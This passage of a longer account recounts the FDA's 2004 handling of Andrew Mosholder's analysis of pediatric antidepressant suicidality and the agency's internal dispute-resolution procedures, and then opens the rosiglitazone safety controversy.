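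In *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs* (2004), Mosholder combined the results of 22 placebo-controlled trials with 4,250 patients. He counted only each patient's first suicide-related event. Of the 2,298 patients on an antidepressant, 74 had such an event, compared with 34 of the 1,952 on placebo. No patients died by suicide.

Because patients stayed in the trials for different lengths of time, he divided the number of events by the patient-years of treatment. The rate was 0.18 events per patient-year on the drugs (74 ÷ 406.9) and 0.10 on placebo (34 ÷ 347.6). He then combined the trials with the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares drug with placebo within each trial before averaging, so that a trial with unusually ill patients does not distort the total. The combined ratio of drug to placebo was 1.86, with a 95 percent interval of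 1.25 to 2.78. For serious events, the ratio was 1.89 (1.18 to 3.04).

In the depression trials, Mosholder estimated one additional serious event for every 12 patient-years on a drug. Patients in those trials took the drug for about nine weeks on average, so that is roughly one additional event for every 70 patients treated. The absence of suicides was only mildly reassuring, because he calculated that with so little treatment time, the true rate could still have been as high as one suicide in 136 patient-years.

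The increase was statistically clear for paroxetine and venlafaxine (Effexor) individually. Fluoxetine (Prozac) had a ratio of 0.88, but the interval ran from 0.34 to 2.30, so a doubling of risk remained possible. Fluoxetine was also the only one of the drugs the FDA had approved for depression in children. Only three of 15 pediatric depression trials had shown a benefit, and two of those three tested fluoxetine.

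Mosholder recommended that, while further analyses went on, the FDA discourage off-label (unapproved) use of antidepressants in children, especially drugs other than fluoxetine for depression. He also wanted the agency to tell patients not to stop treatment suddenly. British regulators had already advised against most of these drugs for depressed children in December 2003.

### Off the February agenda

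Mosholder had presented an early version of his analysis to senior managers in September 2003, and Katz wrote to him afterwards that he had done a superb job. In October the FDA announced an advisory committee meeting for February 2, 2004, to discuss both how to analyze the trials and "the results of analyses conducted to date". A draft agenda from December gave Mosholder 45 minutes.

On January 6 Katz told Mosholder by telephone that someone else would present the trial data, because Mosholder's view of the data differed from that of the division, which was in charge of the meeting. Six days later the FDA announced that the committee would not consider regulatory action because the definitive analyses were unfinished.

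Mosholder still spoke on February 2, but about the adverse event reports that doctors and patients send to the FDA. Anne Trontell, deputy director of the drug safety office, had told him to prepare brief remarks on his trial analysis in case a committee member asked about it. No one asked, although the *San Francisco Chronicle* had reported the day before that the FDA was withholding the analysis.

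Senator Grassley gave a harsher account in a letter to the FDA that June, which appears in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley questions FDA about information on antidepressants, suicide* (2004). Drawing on interviews with FDA staff, he wrote that managers had scripted Mosholder's answers and had suggested he might be allowed to present if he changed his recommendations. The Office of New Drugs had also wanted him to show "reporting rates", or reported events divided by prescriptions. Mosholder refused because most reactions go unreported, so the rates would have made the drugs look safer than they were.

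Grassley believed that Mosholder lost his place more because of his recommendation than because of the state of the data. Mosholder's testimony to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce gives that view less support. He attributed his removal to the division's lack of confidence in the data, and said the rewording was proposed in March, when his supervisors were signing off on the final report. He recalled that Trontell's version would have advised caution with the drugs without steering patients toward fluoxetine. He declined it. One supervisor agreed with his report, while Trontell and another manager attached memoranda explaining where they disagreed.

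The committee became worried even without his figures. In *FDA advisory panel calls for suicide warnings over new antidepressants*, Moynihan (2004) describes the committee's call for a warning as a surprise. According to California Healthline's *FDA Committee Recommends Stronger Warnings on Use of Certain Antidepressants in Children*, Thomas Laughren, who led the division's psychiatric drugs team, said that the FDA would probably act "sooner rather than later".

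### The managers' case for waiting

The division objected mainly that the companies had decided for themselves, and inconsistently, which events to count. Mosholder listed several examples. Forest, the sponsor of citalopram (Celexa), had searched its serious events without hiding who had taken the drug. It had also counted six patients as having attempted suicide only because their records used the term "suicide attempt", without any description of self-injury. Sponsors kept counting events for different lengths of time after treatment. The events ranged from overdoses that needed hospital treatment to a girl on paroxetine slapping her own face and a girl on placebo kicking a cabinet.

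These doubts predated January, so managers had not invented them then as an excuse. At the September briefing, some attendees asked whether the cases included self-injury without any wish to die. In October the division requested data on individual patients, and by late November it was gathering material for experts at Columbia University, who would reclassify every case without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

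Managers also feared the effects of a false alarm. In April 2004 the FDA told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that Mosholder's conclusion might have looked like an agency determination and led patients who were benefiting to stop their medicine. Robert Temple, the agency's associate director of medical policy, said that "people could die" if the FDA wrongly discouraged treatment, according to California Healthline's *FDA Official Admits Agency Withheld Report on Antidepressants and Suicide in Children*. Katz later said, in CBS News' *Antidepressant Warnings Weighed*, that wrongly making the drugs look either dangerous or safe early on could have had disastrous consequences.

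Mosholder answered the point about classification by arguing that careless counting usually makes a difference between drug and placebo look smaller. For example, if 30 of 1,000 patients on a drug and 15 of 1,000 on placebo have real suicidal events, the ratio is 2. If 15 irrelevant events are wrongly counted in each group, the counts become 45 and 30, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The errors would create a false alarm only if they fell mainly in one group, and he could not think of a reason they would. He expected the new analysis to change the results for individual drugs but not the overall finding.

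The managers had good reasons to reclassify the cases, but much weaker reasons to withhold the existing result from a committee of experts they had invited to discuss how to analyze those same trials. The committee could have heard the estimate and the objections to it on the same day.

### The leak inquiry and the hearings

The Deseret News article *FDA scientist barred from giving anti depressant report* quotes a senior FDA official saying the study was not "finalized". That was literally true, since Mosholder did not complete the final version until February 18. On March 3, two agents from the FDA's Office of Internal Affairs questioned him about the leak, and he stated in writing that he was not the source.

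The FDA told Grassley that the inquiry was meant to find out whether anyone had improperly disclosed sensitive information. Staff in the drug safety office told his investigators that it was meant to find the leaker and had frightened people. The Senate Finance Committee published Grassley's complaint that the agency's answer was misleading. An investigation like this gives other reviewers a reason to keep quiet, whatever its motive.

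By then both houses of Congress were investigating. At the House hearing, committee chairman Joe Barton asked why an expert panel could not have heard differing views. He also asked what the FDA had done since 1996, when another reviewer, James Knudsen, had raised a possible increase in suicidality in pediatric trials of sertraline (Zoloft). Mosholder testified that disagreements were common at the agency but that nobody had taken a presentation away from him before. He had heard of several similar incidents. He still held his post in the drug safety office.

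### The Columbia reclassification

*Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) describes the reanalysis. The FDA first widened the search by asking sponsors for narratives of all serious events, accidental injuries and accidental overdoses. Ten specialists in youth suicide sorted the resulting 427 narratives without knowing which treatment each patient had received. They judged 260 to be unrelated to suicidality.

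Tarek Hammad, a reviewer in the neuropharmacology division, then ran the statistics. His main outcome covered suicide attempts, preparation for an attempt, and suicidal thoughts. A wider outcome added self-injury with unclear intent and cases with too little information to classify. Mosholder had suggested a similar test, with the doubtful cases first included and then excluded. Hammad also included TADS, a new, publicly funded trial of fluoxetine in adolescents, which brought the total to 24 trials and 4,582 patients.

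| | Mosholder | Hammad and colleagues, main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 22 | 24 |
| Patients | 4,250 | 4,582 |
| Who classified the events | Sponsors | Ten outside experts |
| Patients with events on a drug | 74 of 2,298 (3.2%) | 61 of 2,414 (2.5%) |
| Patients with events on placebo | 34 of 1,952 (1.7%) | 26 of 2,073 (1.3%) |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 1.86 (1.25–2.78) | 1.95 (1.28–2.98) |

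The experts' stricter definition lowered the number of events in both groups and left the ratio almost unchanged. Mosholder's ratio compares events per year of treatment and Hammad's compares patients, but this makes little difference because the drug and placebo groups spent similar lengths of time in most trials. TADS doesn't explain the agreement either, because Hammad's ratio was already 1.8 before he added it.

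About 13 more patients in every 1,000 had suicidal thoughts or behavior on a drug than on placebo. For the wider outcome, the excess was about 20 in 1,000, and the ratio rose to 2.19.

The reanalysis also found contrary evidence. In 17 of the trials, doctors had asked about suicidal thoughts at scheduled visits as part of a depression questionnaire, and those scores showed no increase on the drugs. The ratio for worsening was 0.92 (0.76 to 1.11). Hammad and colleagues found this "somewhat troubling", though the questionnaires may have missed events between visits. They also suggested the kind of one-sided bias that Mosholder had found hard to imagine: patients on a drug might talk more freely about suicidal thoughts, or have other side effects that made doctors look more closely. Blind reclassification cannot correct for this, because the experts could judge only recorded events. Hammad and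 colleagues still considered the finding of increased risk robust.

### February to October

The reanalysis was ready in July 2004. In September, Hammad and Mosholder both presented their results to the advisory committee, which voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning. In October, the FDA ordered one for all antidepressants, along with a guide for patients and families, but did not forbid the use of the drugs in children.

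On March 22 the FDA advised doctors to watch patients on antidepressants for signs of suicidality, but said it had not concluded that the drugs were the cause. Doctors did not have an official estimate of the risk, or Mosholder's advice about which drugs to avoid, until the agency posted his report online in late summer.

The harm from that wait is hard to quantify. Hammad's figures imply about 1,300 additional cases of suicidal thoughts or behavior during the first weeks of treatment for every 100,000 children who began it in those months. An earlier warning would have prevented only some of these cases, since many families would have chosen the drugs anyway. The number of children who began treatment is also unclear. According to California Healthline, the FDA testified that 8.1 million people aged 12 to 17 had antidepressant prescriptions in 2002, but that would be about a third of the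 age group, so the figure probably counts prescriptions rather than people.

Reclassifying the cases took months but produced better evidence. The neuropharmacology division came to accept the finding, and the companies could no longer blame it on sloppily labeled cases. With TADS included, the ratio for fluoxetine rose from Mosholder's 0.88 to 1.52 (0.75 to 3.09), which weakened his suggestion that fluoxetine might carry less risk, although TADS also confirmed that the drug worked. But the FDA could have published an interim warning based on the first result in February and revised it in September.

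### Did the warning keep children from treatment?

By April 2007 the FDA had extended the boxed warning to patients under 25, and some researchers thought the warning was doing harm. The Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007) reports on a study led by Robert Gibbons of the University of Illinois at Chicago, which found rising youth suicide rates in the United States and the Netherlands and linked them to a fall in antidepressant prescriptions after the warnings. Earlier figures were consistent with this. Among American males aged 15 to 19, suicides fell from 17.6 per 100,000 in 1992 to 12.2 in 2002, and other research had associated growing antidepressant use with fewer adolescent suicides.

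National trends like these are weak evidence about cause, because they do not show whether the young people who died had gone without antidepressants, and many other things affect suicide rates. But they are based on actual deaths, which the trials were too small to study.

The trials offer better evidence of what children lose without treatment. NEJM Clinician's *Slightly increased risk for suicidal ideation with antidepressant use* summarizes a meta-analysis of 27 pediatric trials, in which 61 percent of depressed patients improved on a drug and 50 percent on placebo. The gap was wider for obsessive-compulsive disorder (52 against 32 percent) and for other anxiety disorders (69 against 39 percent). In depression, about 11 more patients in 100 improved on a drug than on placebo, while Hammad's analysis implies that one or two more in 100 became suicidal. The comparison favors treatment only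 if one accepts that an improvement on a rating scale can offset a suicide attempt. The average also hides the difference between fluoxetine and drugs that had mostly failed in children.

*Duty to Warn*, a 2020 commentary, defends the boxed warning. It cites an odds ratio of 1.71 (1.14 to 2.77) for suicidality in the trials that the Columbia experts had coded, and a similar increase in agitation or hostility. This supports the warning's accuracy but doesn't address Gibbons's argument, which was about how doctors and families reacted to it. An accurate warning about the first weeks of treatment can still frighten away patients whom the drug would have helped. Temple had feared this in 2004, but reclassifying the trials could not have shown him how large the effect would be.

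## The FDA's written procedures for differing opinions

When Andrew Mosholder declined to reword his report on antidepressants in 2004, his managers left it unchanged and attached memoranda explaining where they disagreed. Since 1996 the drug center had required supervisors who disagreed with a review of a drug application to do much the same. But its rules covered what staff put in the file and gave Mosholder no way to regain his place on an advisory committee's agenda. The FDA has since added several kinds of appeal to more senior officials, which can go as far as the commissioner.

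### Two regulations and a procedure from 1996

The procedures rest on two FDA regulations. The first, 21 CFR 10.70, covers records. FDA's *Resolution of Disputes* (1996), a drug center procedure, quotes its main requirements. Employees who handle a matter must keep a complete administrative file that includes individual employees' recommendations. The file must "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion" and the basis on which the agency settled them. The second, 21 CFR 10.75, lets a supervisor review a subordinate's decision, on his own initiative or at the request of an employee or an outside party such as a sponsor. It also allows appeals after the agency has made a decision.

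In 1996 the drug center treated a review as the reviewer's own work. Once she had signed it, nobody could alter it or remove it from the file, and she could correct it only by adding another document. A supervisor could comment on drafts and argue with her, but he could not order her to change the review. If they still disagreed, he had to write a memorandum explaining the disagreement and his reasons, give her a copy, and send the file to the division director. If he signed her review, he was personally endorsing its conclusions, not just its format.

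Either party to a disagreement could ask to meet the division director and then the office director, and a deputy center director could make the final ruling. The procedure had no deadlines and no formal document for starting an appeal.

The procedures offered protection only once the reviewer had signed the review. The FDA did not count early drafts as part of the file, and staff could discard them. Most comments on drafts are ordinary editing, but a manager can also use them to ask for a softer conclusion without leaving a record. In August 2004, Graham's managers objected to a draft conference poster, which the rules for reviewing applications did not cover.

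### The pilot of November 2004

On November 4, 2004, five weeks after Merck withdrew rofecoxib and two weeks before the Senate hearing, the drug center introduced a pilot program for the most serious disputes. Under FDA's *Documenting Differing Professional Opinions and Dispute Resolution* (2004), any employee could file a "differing professional opinion" if she believed that an action, or a failure to act, could significantly harm public health. She could send it to the center's ombudsman, an official who handles complaints informally, without going through her supervisor.

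If the center accepted the filing, the center director appointed a panel chair, usually an office director. The chair added two or three members, including one from a list of at least three FDA employees that the dissenter had to supply. As far as possible, the panel was to exclude people who had taken part in the decision. It had 30 calendar days to make a recommendation after receiving the information it needed, and the center director then had five business days to decide.

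In its 2006 report, GAO objected that the center director helped decide whether to open a case, appointed the chair and made the final ruling. It had similar doubts about the Drug Safety Oversight Board, which the FDA had created in 2005 partly to settle disputes between offices. Eleven of the board's voting members came from the drug center, including the heads of the Office of New Drugs and the safety office. The board could only advise the center director. Members who had worked on a drug's approval or safety review could not vote on that drug. By February 2006 the board had not handled a formal dispute.

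The FDA had also drafted a policy that would have helped safety staff before a dispute became formal. Every recommendation for a major safety action, such as withdrawing a drug, would have led to a division-level meeting, even if the employee's supervisor disagreed. The division could still have decided not to take the recommendation further. In 2009 the agency told GAO that its process had changed and it no longer planned to adopt the policy.

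### From the pilot to a single policy

The FDA had planned to evaluate the pilot after a year. In September 2007 it told GAO that the procedure was still in draft. That year the agency also began reviewing how all its centers handled disputes. The review led to an agency-wide guide, SMG 9010.1, which took effect in January 2009.

In that guide, the FDA (2009) required each center to have a written procedure with time limits, a faster route for urgent disputes and a promise of protection from retaliation. Center directors had to give a written opinion on any dispute that reached them. The guide also created an appeal from the center to the commissioner. Centers were to adopt the required elements during fiscal 2008, which had ended before the guide took effect. The FDA's device center based parts of its version on a directive of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

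The drug center issued two revised procedures on September 16, 2010, one for disputes within a management chain and one for the panel that had begun as the pilot. It also issued Equal Voice that day, a policy on how different disciplines should take part in a decision. FDAnews' *FDA Updates Dispute Resolution Process Within the Agency* reports that the new policy called for "open communication and exchange of ideas". According to Pink Sheet's *CDER “Equal Voice” Policy Does Not Mean Equal Weight In Decision-Making*, each discipline would get equal time but not equal weight. Safety staff had a stronger promise, because their office's agreement with the Office of New Drugs gave both offices "equal weight" on significant safety issues.

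In April 2022 the drug center canceled the two separate appeal procedures and moved both into the Equal Voice policy, which now covers employees' disagreements with their own supervisors and with other offices. The center revised the policy again on August 12, 2025. The only reason the FDA gives is compliance with Executive Order 14151, President Trump's order ending federal diversity, equity and inclusion programs. Managers are still asked to create "an inclusive and safe environment" for people who disagree with them. The FDA listed this version as current in February 2026.

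The current policy does not include the 1996 sentence that barred a supervisor from directing a reviewer to change her review. Instead, it bars managers from pressuring staff "to change their viewpoints if alignment cannot be achieved". This rule covers more than application reviews, but it is vaguer. Pressure is harder to recognize than an order to rewrite a document, because a manager can usually describe it as discussion.

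### What alignment means

Under the current policy, the center must first establish who will make a decision. This person, often the signatory authority, must ask every relevant discipline for its view. Each discipline chooses representatives, who check with their managers that their position is consistent with the discipline's policies. The decision-maker then tells the staff what he plans to decide and how he considered each discipline's advice. If he disagrees with a discipline, he must explain why early enough for its staff to raise the matter with more senior officials.

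The aim is "alignment", which the FDA defines as general support for a decision, not necessarily agreement with it. People align with a decision when they support it because they know that the decision-maker considered all the relevant views and options, and that the decision is based on evidence, is workable and serves patients. A statistician who recommended refusing a drug can align with its approval, and her review stays in the file with its original recommendation.

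The distinction is useful, because an agency that needed unanimity would decide very little. But the definition combines two things. A reviewer may accept that her manager listened to her and still think the evidence does not support his decision. If so, she doesn't meet the definition, and the policy allows her to keep objecting. That may be hard in practice when everyone else in the meeting has aligned and the goal date is close. A record that the team was aligned is weak evidence that its members agreed.

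If staff do not reach agreement, the FDA wants them to try informal methods first, such as talking privately, bringing in more experts or holding a larger meeting. They can then take the matter to the next level of management. An employee may start a formal appeal at any time, although the center asks employees to be "judicious" about it.

### The dispute statement and appeals up the chain

A formal appeal begins with a dispute statement, in which the employee describes the position she disagrees with, the changes she wants and her reasons. She must sign and date the statement, list its recipients, and send it to the administrative file with copies to her supervisors and other relevant staff. After that, nobody may change or remove it.

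The statement must keep to the facts, regulations and policies at issue. It may not contain defamatory remarks, undocumented charges or personnel complaints. These rules help keep the argument on the science, but a reviewer who suspects her manager of defending his own earlier approval has to leave that suspicion out unless she can document it.

She must also confirm that the appeal contains no new information and that the original decision-maker had the chance to review everything she now relies on.

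Procedure A is for disputes within one management chain. The appeal goes to the official one level above the decision-maker. That official considers the arguments, decides, and adds a memorandum explaining the decision to the file. A dissenter who still cannot accept the decision can repeat the process at each level up to the center director. The official who settles the appeal should also take over signing the underlying decision, so that an overruled subordinate does not have to sign it.

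Procedure B is for disputes across management chains, for example between an epidemiologist in the safety office and a review division in the Office of New Drugs. Only the center director oversees both offices. An appeal under this procedure also goes to the official one level above the decision-maker. If a division director made the decision, the safety office's appeal is first heard by an office director in the Office of New Drugs, who is part of the other side's management. The office director should invite his counterparts in the safety office to give their views, but he makes the decision himself.

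Procedure B works best for a dissenter whose own office supports her. Representatives of a discipline are expected to put forward its position, and an employee who disagrees with it can use Procedure A to challenge her own managers. Unless she wins that argument, her view may reach the office that approves drugs only as a document in the file. Graham and Mosholder would have faced this problem, since some managers in the safety office also opposed their conclusions.

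Neither procedure sets a deadline for managers to answer. The FDA only recommends that everyone act promptly, although the agency-wide guide requires each center's procedure to include a time limit for a written opinion.

### Procedure C

Procedure C, the successor to the 2004 pilot, takes a dispute directly to the center director and a temporary panel. The FDA reserves it for urgent cases in which Procedures A and B would probably take too long, and an employee believes that a decision, or the lack of one, will significantly damage the agency's work to protect public health. A decision can qualify if it goes against the law, the interpretation of the data or precedent without adequate justification, or if it sets a harmful precedent. The procedure is not available if the center director has already ruled on the matter.

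The employee sends the ombuds (as the center now calls its ombudsman) a dispute statement and additional material. She has to describe the kind of disagreement, such as one over method or the interpretation of data, assess the possible harm if the center rejects her view, and explain why she is bypassing the other routes. She may also suggest at least three FDA employees for the panel. The pilot required these suggestions.

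The center director appoints the chair within two business days of accepting the appeal, and the chair chooses the other members, typically two or three, by the fifth day. One must have relevant technical expertise, and another comes from the employee's list. The chair can add an outside expert if time permits, but screening outsiders for conflicts of interest can be slow. Panel members who disagree must record their differences in the report.

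| Step | Time allowed | Approximate calendar days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Ombuds accepts or refuses the appeal | 5 business days | 7 |
| Center director and chair appoint the panel | 5 business days | 14 |
| Panel gathers material and makes a recommendation | 35 business days | 63 |
| Center director decides | 5 business days | 70 |
| Dissenter appeals to the commissioner | 10 calendar days | 80 |
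| Agency board completes its review | Day 60 of the new appeal | 140 |
| Commissioner decides | Day 90 of the new appeal | 170 |

The first four steps add up to 50 business days, or ten weeks without holidays. The panel normally has about 49 calendar days, compared with 30 in the pilot, though the center director can shorten its time. The pilot's 30 days began only when the panel had all the information it needed, so some cases could have taken longer than 30 days overall.

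A ten-week appeal would have taken too long in both 2004 disputes. Katz told Mosholder on January 6 that Mosholder would not present his analysis, and the committee met 27 days later. Graham's managers received his draft poster on August 11. If Graham had filed an appeal that day, the center director's answer would have been due around October 20, three weeks after Merck withdrew the drug.

Under the agency-wide guide, the FDA continues to work on an application during an appeal, and can approve it, unless the center director finds both that the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant public health risk and that postponement would not itself harm public health. The second condition protects patients from losing access to a good drug because one employee objects. It is also hard to meet for a drug that treats a serious disease with few other treatments, since any delay could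 hurt patients if the drug works. Patients may therefore already be taking such a drug when the reviewer who opposed its approval receives an answer to her appeal.

### The appeal to the commissioner

An employee who loses at the center has ten days to appeal in writing to the Office of Scientific Integrity in the commissioner's office, describing the history of the dispute, the possible harm to public health and the remedy she wants. A board led by the FDA's chief scientist reviews the case. The board includes the centers' ombudsmen, but members from the center involved take no part in its deliberations. This is the first stage at which someone outside the center director's authority judges the dispute.

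The board reviews whether the center followed its procedures, considered all the relevant evidence, and let the dissenter express her concerns at every appropriate level. It does not decide who was right. If it finds that the center met these requirements, the center's decision stands. Otherwise, it recommends that the commissioner return the case to the center director, who decides again. In its 2009 report, GAO described this as a check on process that did not consider the scientific merits. That is mostly right, although a board probably has to judge some of the science to tell whether the center ignored relevant evidence.

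The FDA set the limit because it wants scientists close to the work to settle disputes, and it describes the appeal as "not a replacement for robust and fair Center-level processes". A board with 60 days and no specialists in the disease might well make worse decisions than the center. But if a center director listens carefully, writes a full memorandum and still makes a scientific mistake, the appeal offers no obvious remedy. Staff took the dispute over eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, through this process in 2016.

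The FDA has a separate guide for disputes between centers (FDA, 2014). Under it, only the directors of the centers involved can take a case to the commissioner. An employee who disagrees with the centers' settlement has to start again under her own center's procedure. Both agency-wide guides were still listed in the FDA's *Agency Program Directives, Volume IV* in September 2026.

### Who decides whether to hear the case

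The ombuds decides whether to accept a Procedure C appeal "in consultation with the Center Director". GAO had criticized this feature in the pilot, and an FDA official told GAO in 2009 that the consultation was important because the ombuds lacked the director's scientific expertise. This lack of expertise is a real difficulty because someone has to distinguish serious public health disputes from routine ones. But the center could have asked a scientist from another center, or the chief scientist, to advise the ombuds.

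The same official conceded that the ombudsman did not meet the independence standards of the Coalition of Federal Ombudsmen, a professional group. According to the FDA's *Ombudsman's 2018 Annual Report*, the ombudsman reported to the head of an office that reported to the center director. She could recommend changes but not require them. The ombudsman and her assistant still listed independence among the standards they followed.

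GAO recommended in 2006 that the FDA make the program more independent. In 2009 the drug center replied that its planned changes did not address the recommendation. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, based on FDA information from 2012. Yet under the current policy the center director still advises on whether to accept the case, appoints the panel's chair and makes the final decision. A director who already favors the contested decision can therefore influence the appeal at each stage. The director must answer the panel's recommendation in a written memorandum, however, which makes it harder to dismiss the dissent without giving reasons.

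An employee whose appeal the ombuds refuses can use Procedure A or B instead, or appeal the refusal to the commissioner's office within ten days. That appeal may not work, because under the agency-wide guide the board takes only cases in which the center director has ruled on the scientific question, and after a refusal the director may not have done so. Neither document explains how to resolve this.

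The ombuds must also notify everyone in the dissenter's management chain, whether the center accepts the appeal or refuses it. The center gives no specific reason for this rule. Managers do need to know about an appeal to answer it, and the dispute statement goes to the dissenter's supervisors in any case. But she risks annoying her superiors before she knows whether anyone will hear her case. The FDA says it is "absolutely committed" to protecting her from retaliation, the same phrase it used in 2004, but the policy includes no penalty for managers who retaliate and no way to report them. The agency-wide guide refers employees to the federal whistleblower laws.

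### When a new analysis sends the case back

A dissenter with new information must give it to the original decision-maker before using it in an appeal. The FDA bases this rule on 21 CFR 10.75, which limits the reviewing official to the administrative file and sends new information back down for re-evaluation. The rule makes sense because a manager should have a chance to change his mind before his superiors overrule him, and because appeals would take much longer if each level had to review evidence that nobody had examined before.

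The drug center goes beyond the wording of the regulation by counting new analyses of old data as new information. This could seriously hinder statisticians, who often answer an objection by redoing the analysis. For example, if a manager rejects a finding like Mosholder's because the sponsors included some doubtful cases of self-harm, the obvious reply is to remove those cases and recalculate the risk. But under this rule, the recalculation goes back to the same manager, and the appeal has to wait until he has considered it.

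This need not happen more than once, because the analysis is no longer new after he has seen it. But it takes time, and formal appeals tend to arise when little time is left. A reviewer who expects a dispute would do well to include every analysis she may need in her original review, even those that answer objections nobody has raised yet.

### What the public can see

The drug center's policy does not require anyone to publish a dispute statement, a panel's recommendation or the center director's answer. The decision-maker gives copies of these documents to the people involved and puts the documents in the administrative file. Whether they become public depends mainly on a separate law.

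Congress rewrote section 505(l) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 to require the FDA to publish an approval package on its website. The package is due within 30 days of approval if the agency has not approved the drug's active ingredient before, and within 30 days of the third Freedom of Information Act request for any other drug. It must include the FDA's own documents from its review of the application and the summary review, which describes any disagreements. The FDA must post the summary review within 48 hours of approval unless it needs to remove confidential material.

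The same section gives part of the 1996 procedure the force of law. A scientific review of an application is the reviewer's work, and neither she nor her managers may change it once it is final. The drug center can rewrite its own policy, as it did in 2022, but removing this protection would take an act of Congress. Like the 1996 rule, the protection covers only the final version, so it does not prevent pressure on a reviewer to change a draft.

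The 2007 law addresses much of the criticism about secrecy for new drugs that the FDA approves, because the agency must publish its review documents, which would normally include any dispute statement about the approval. But publication comes only after the decision. The requirement does not apply when the FDA refuses an application, even if some reviewers wanted to approve it. It also does not clearly cover disputes over drugs already on the market when no application is pending. Graham's and Mosholder's analyses involved disputes of this kind, and the law would not by itself have made the FDA publish either analysis.

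Publishing a dispute while an application is pending could reveal trade secrets in the file, and reviewers might write less frankly if a sponsor's lawyers and investors could read their arguments. These objections are weaker once the agency has decided, and weaker still when the dispute is about the safety of a drug that millions of people take.

### How often staff appeal

By July 2009, almost five years after the pilot began, nobody had used it to resolve a dispute. The ombudsman told GAO that her office managed disagreements so that they never became formal filings. The FDA added that the program was only for individual disputes that employees could not settle with their supervisors.

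GAO's interviews with staff of the Office of New Drugs and the safety office suggest other explanations. Of the 52 employees who answered its questions, 13 had disagreed with an FDA action, or failure to act, that they thought could significantly harm public health. When GAO asked why they had not used the program, seven said they preferred to put their opinion in writing, six did not know the program existed, and three doubted its fairness. None of the 13 preferred to discuss the matter informally with the ombudsman. The sample was small, but these answers do not fit well with the claim that her office was settling such disputes.

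There seems to be no public count of formal appeals by FDA staff for the years since 2009. The *CDER Ombudsman 2016 Annual Report* lists 289 contacts, 74 of them from FDA employees, and mentions advice on "multiple, high priority internal disputes", but it doesn't give the number of formal appeals. Neither does the report covering 2018, which lists 237 contacts, including 54 from employees. Most of the employees wanted advice about a difficult situation, which could be anything from a sponsor's complaint to a problem between centers.

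The agency does have figures on appeals by sponsors, who can challenge the drug center's decisions through a separate process. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, the center received 29 appeals in fiscal 2014. Over the four years from 2011, it granted five and denied 55. Similar figures for staff would show whether Procedure C is in use and how often dissenters win, and the FDA could publish them without revealing anything about a particular drug.

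Without them, the best evidence is still GAO's finding that more than half of the 13 employees preferred to write their objection down. This is often a sensible choice for someone reviewing a new drug, since the FDA has to publish her review if it approves the drug. But an objection from safety staff who study drugs already on the market may never be made public.

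## Rosiglitazone, 2006–2013: safety reviewers who were heard and a finding that stayed disputed

In May 1999, the same month it approved rofecoxib, the FDA approved rosiglitazone (Avandia), GlaxoSmithKline's pill for type 2 diabetes. Steven Nissen, a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who became the drug's leading critic, wrote in *Rosiglitazone* (2013) that the trials behind the approval were small and short, and mainly meant to show that the drug lowered blood sugar. Blood sugar is a surrogate endpoint. Diabetes contributes to heart disease, so a drug that lowers blood sugar but harms the heart may do patients no good.

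The first known danger was heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Rosiglitazone can make patients retain fluid, and in early trials heart failure was more common in patients who took it with insulin than in those who took insulin alone. In 2001 the FDA refused to approve the combination because small improvements in surrogate endpoints did not justify the added risk. Its reviewers asked for longer trials that measured illness and death. Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012), in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA*, found that the agency approved the combination in 2003 although nobody had run such trials.

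### A stronger warning, a year late

In 2006 Rosemary Johann-Liang, a supervisor in the drug safety office, backed a boxed warning about heart failure for rosiglitazone. The FDA did not ask for one until the following year. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach faced questions at a House hearing in June 2007 about the agency's slow response to the drug's heart risks. By then the FDA had requested the boxed warning for both rosiglitazone and pioglitazone (Actos), the only other drug of its class on the US market. The sponsors agreed to add it.

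Johann-Liang resigned. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's Culture and Staff Retention*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, reports that she had felt increasingly isolated and excluded. A former colleague described a "feeling of fear" among some reviewers. This account is secondhand and gives only one side, so it does not establish that managers punished her for the recommendation.

She was right about heart failure. In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) found heart failure in 119 of 2,226 patients on rosiglitazone and 61 of 2,232 on other diabetes drugs in RECORD, the sponsor's large heart-safety trial. Over the trial's five and a half years, that is about 475 additional cases a year for every 100,000 people on the drug. A boxed warning a year earlier would have prevented only some of them, because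 the FDA had already issued less prominent warnings.

### Forty-two trials and a public split

In May 2007 Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski shifted the argument from heart failure to heart attacks. They were able to pool 42 studies with 27,847 patients because GlaxoSmithKline had been required to post its recent trials on a website. The review *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone as on the comparison treatments (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74).

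The FDA and GlaxoSmithKline ran their own pooled analyses and got consistent results. But the trials were not designed to study the heart, and most recorded few or no heart attacks. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warned that with so few events, the result can depend heavily on the statistical method. Under some alternative methods, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant.

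At a joint meeting of two advisory committees on July 30, 2007, the drug safety office argued publicly for withdrawing rosiglitazone, which the Office of New Drugs opposed. Three years earlier, Mosholder had lost his place on a meeting agenda because his division disagreed with him. The committees voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle that can lead to a heart attack. They then voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market, partly because the safety data were weak, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Should Stay On Market, Committee Says* (2007).

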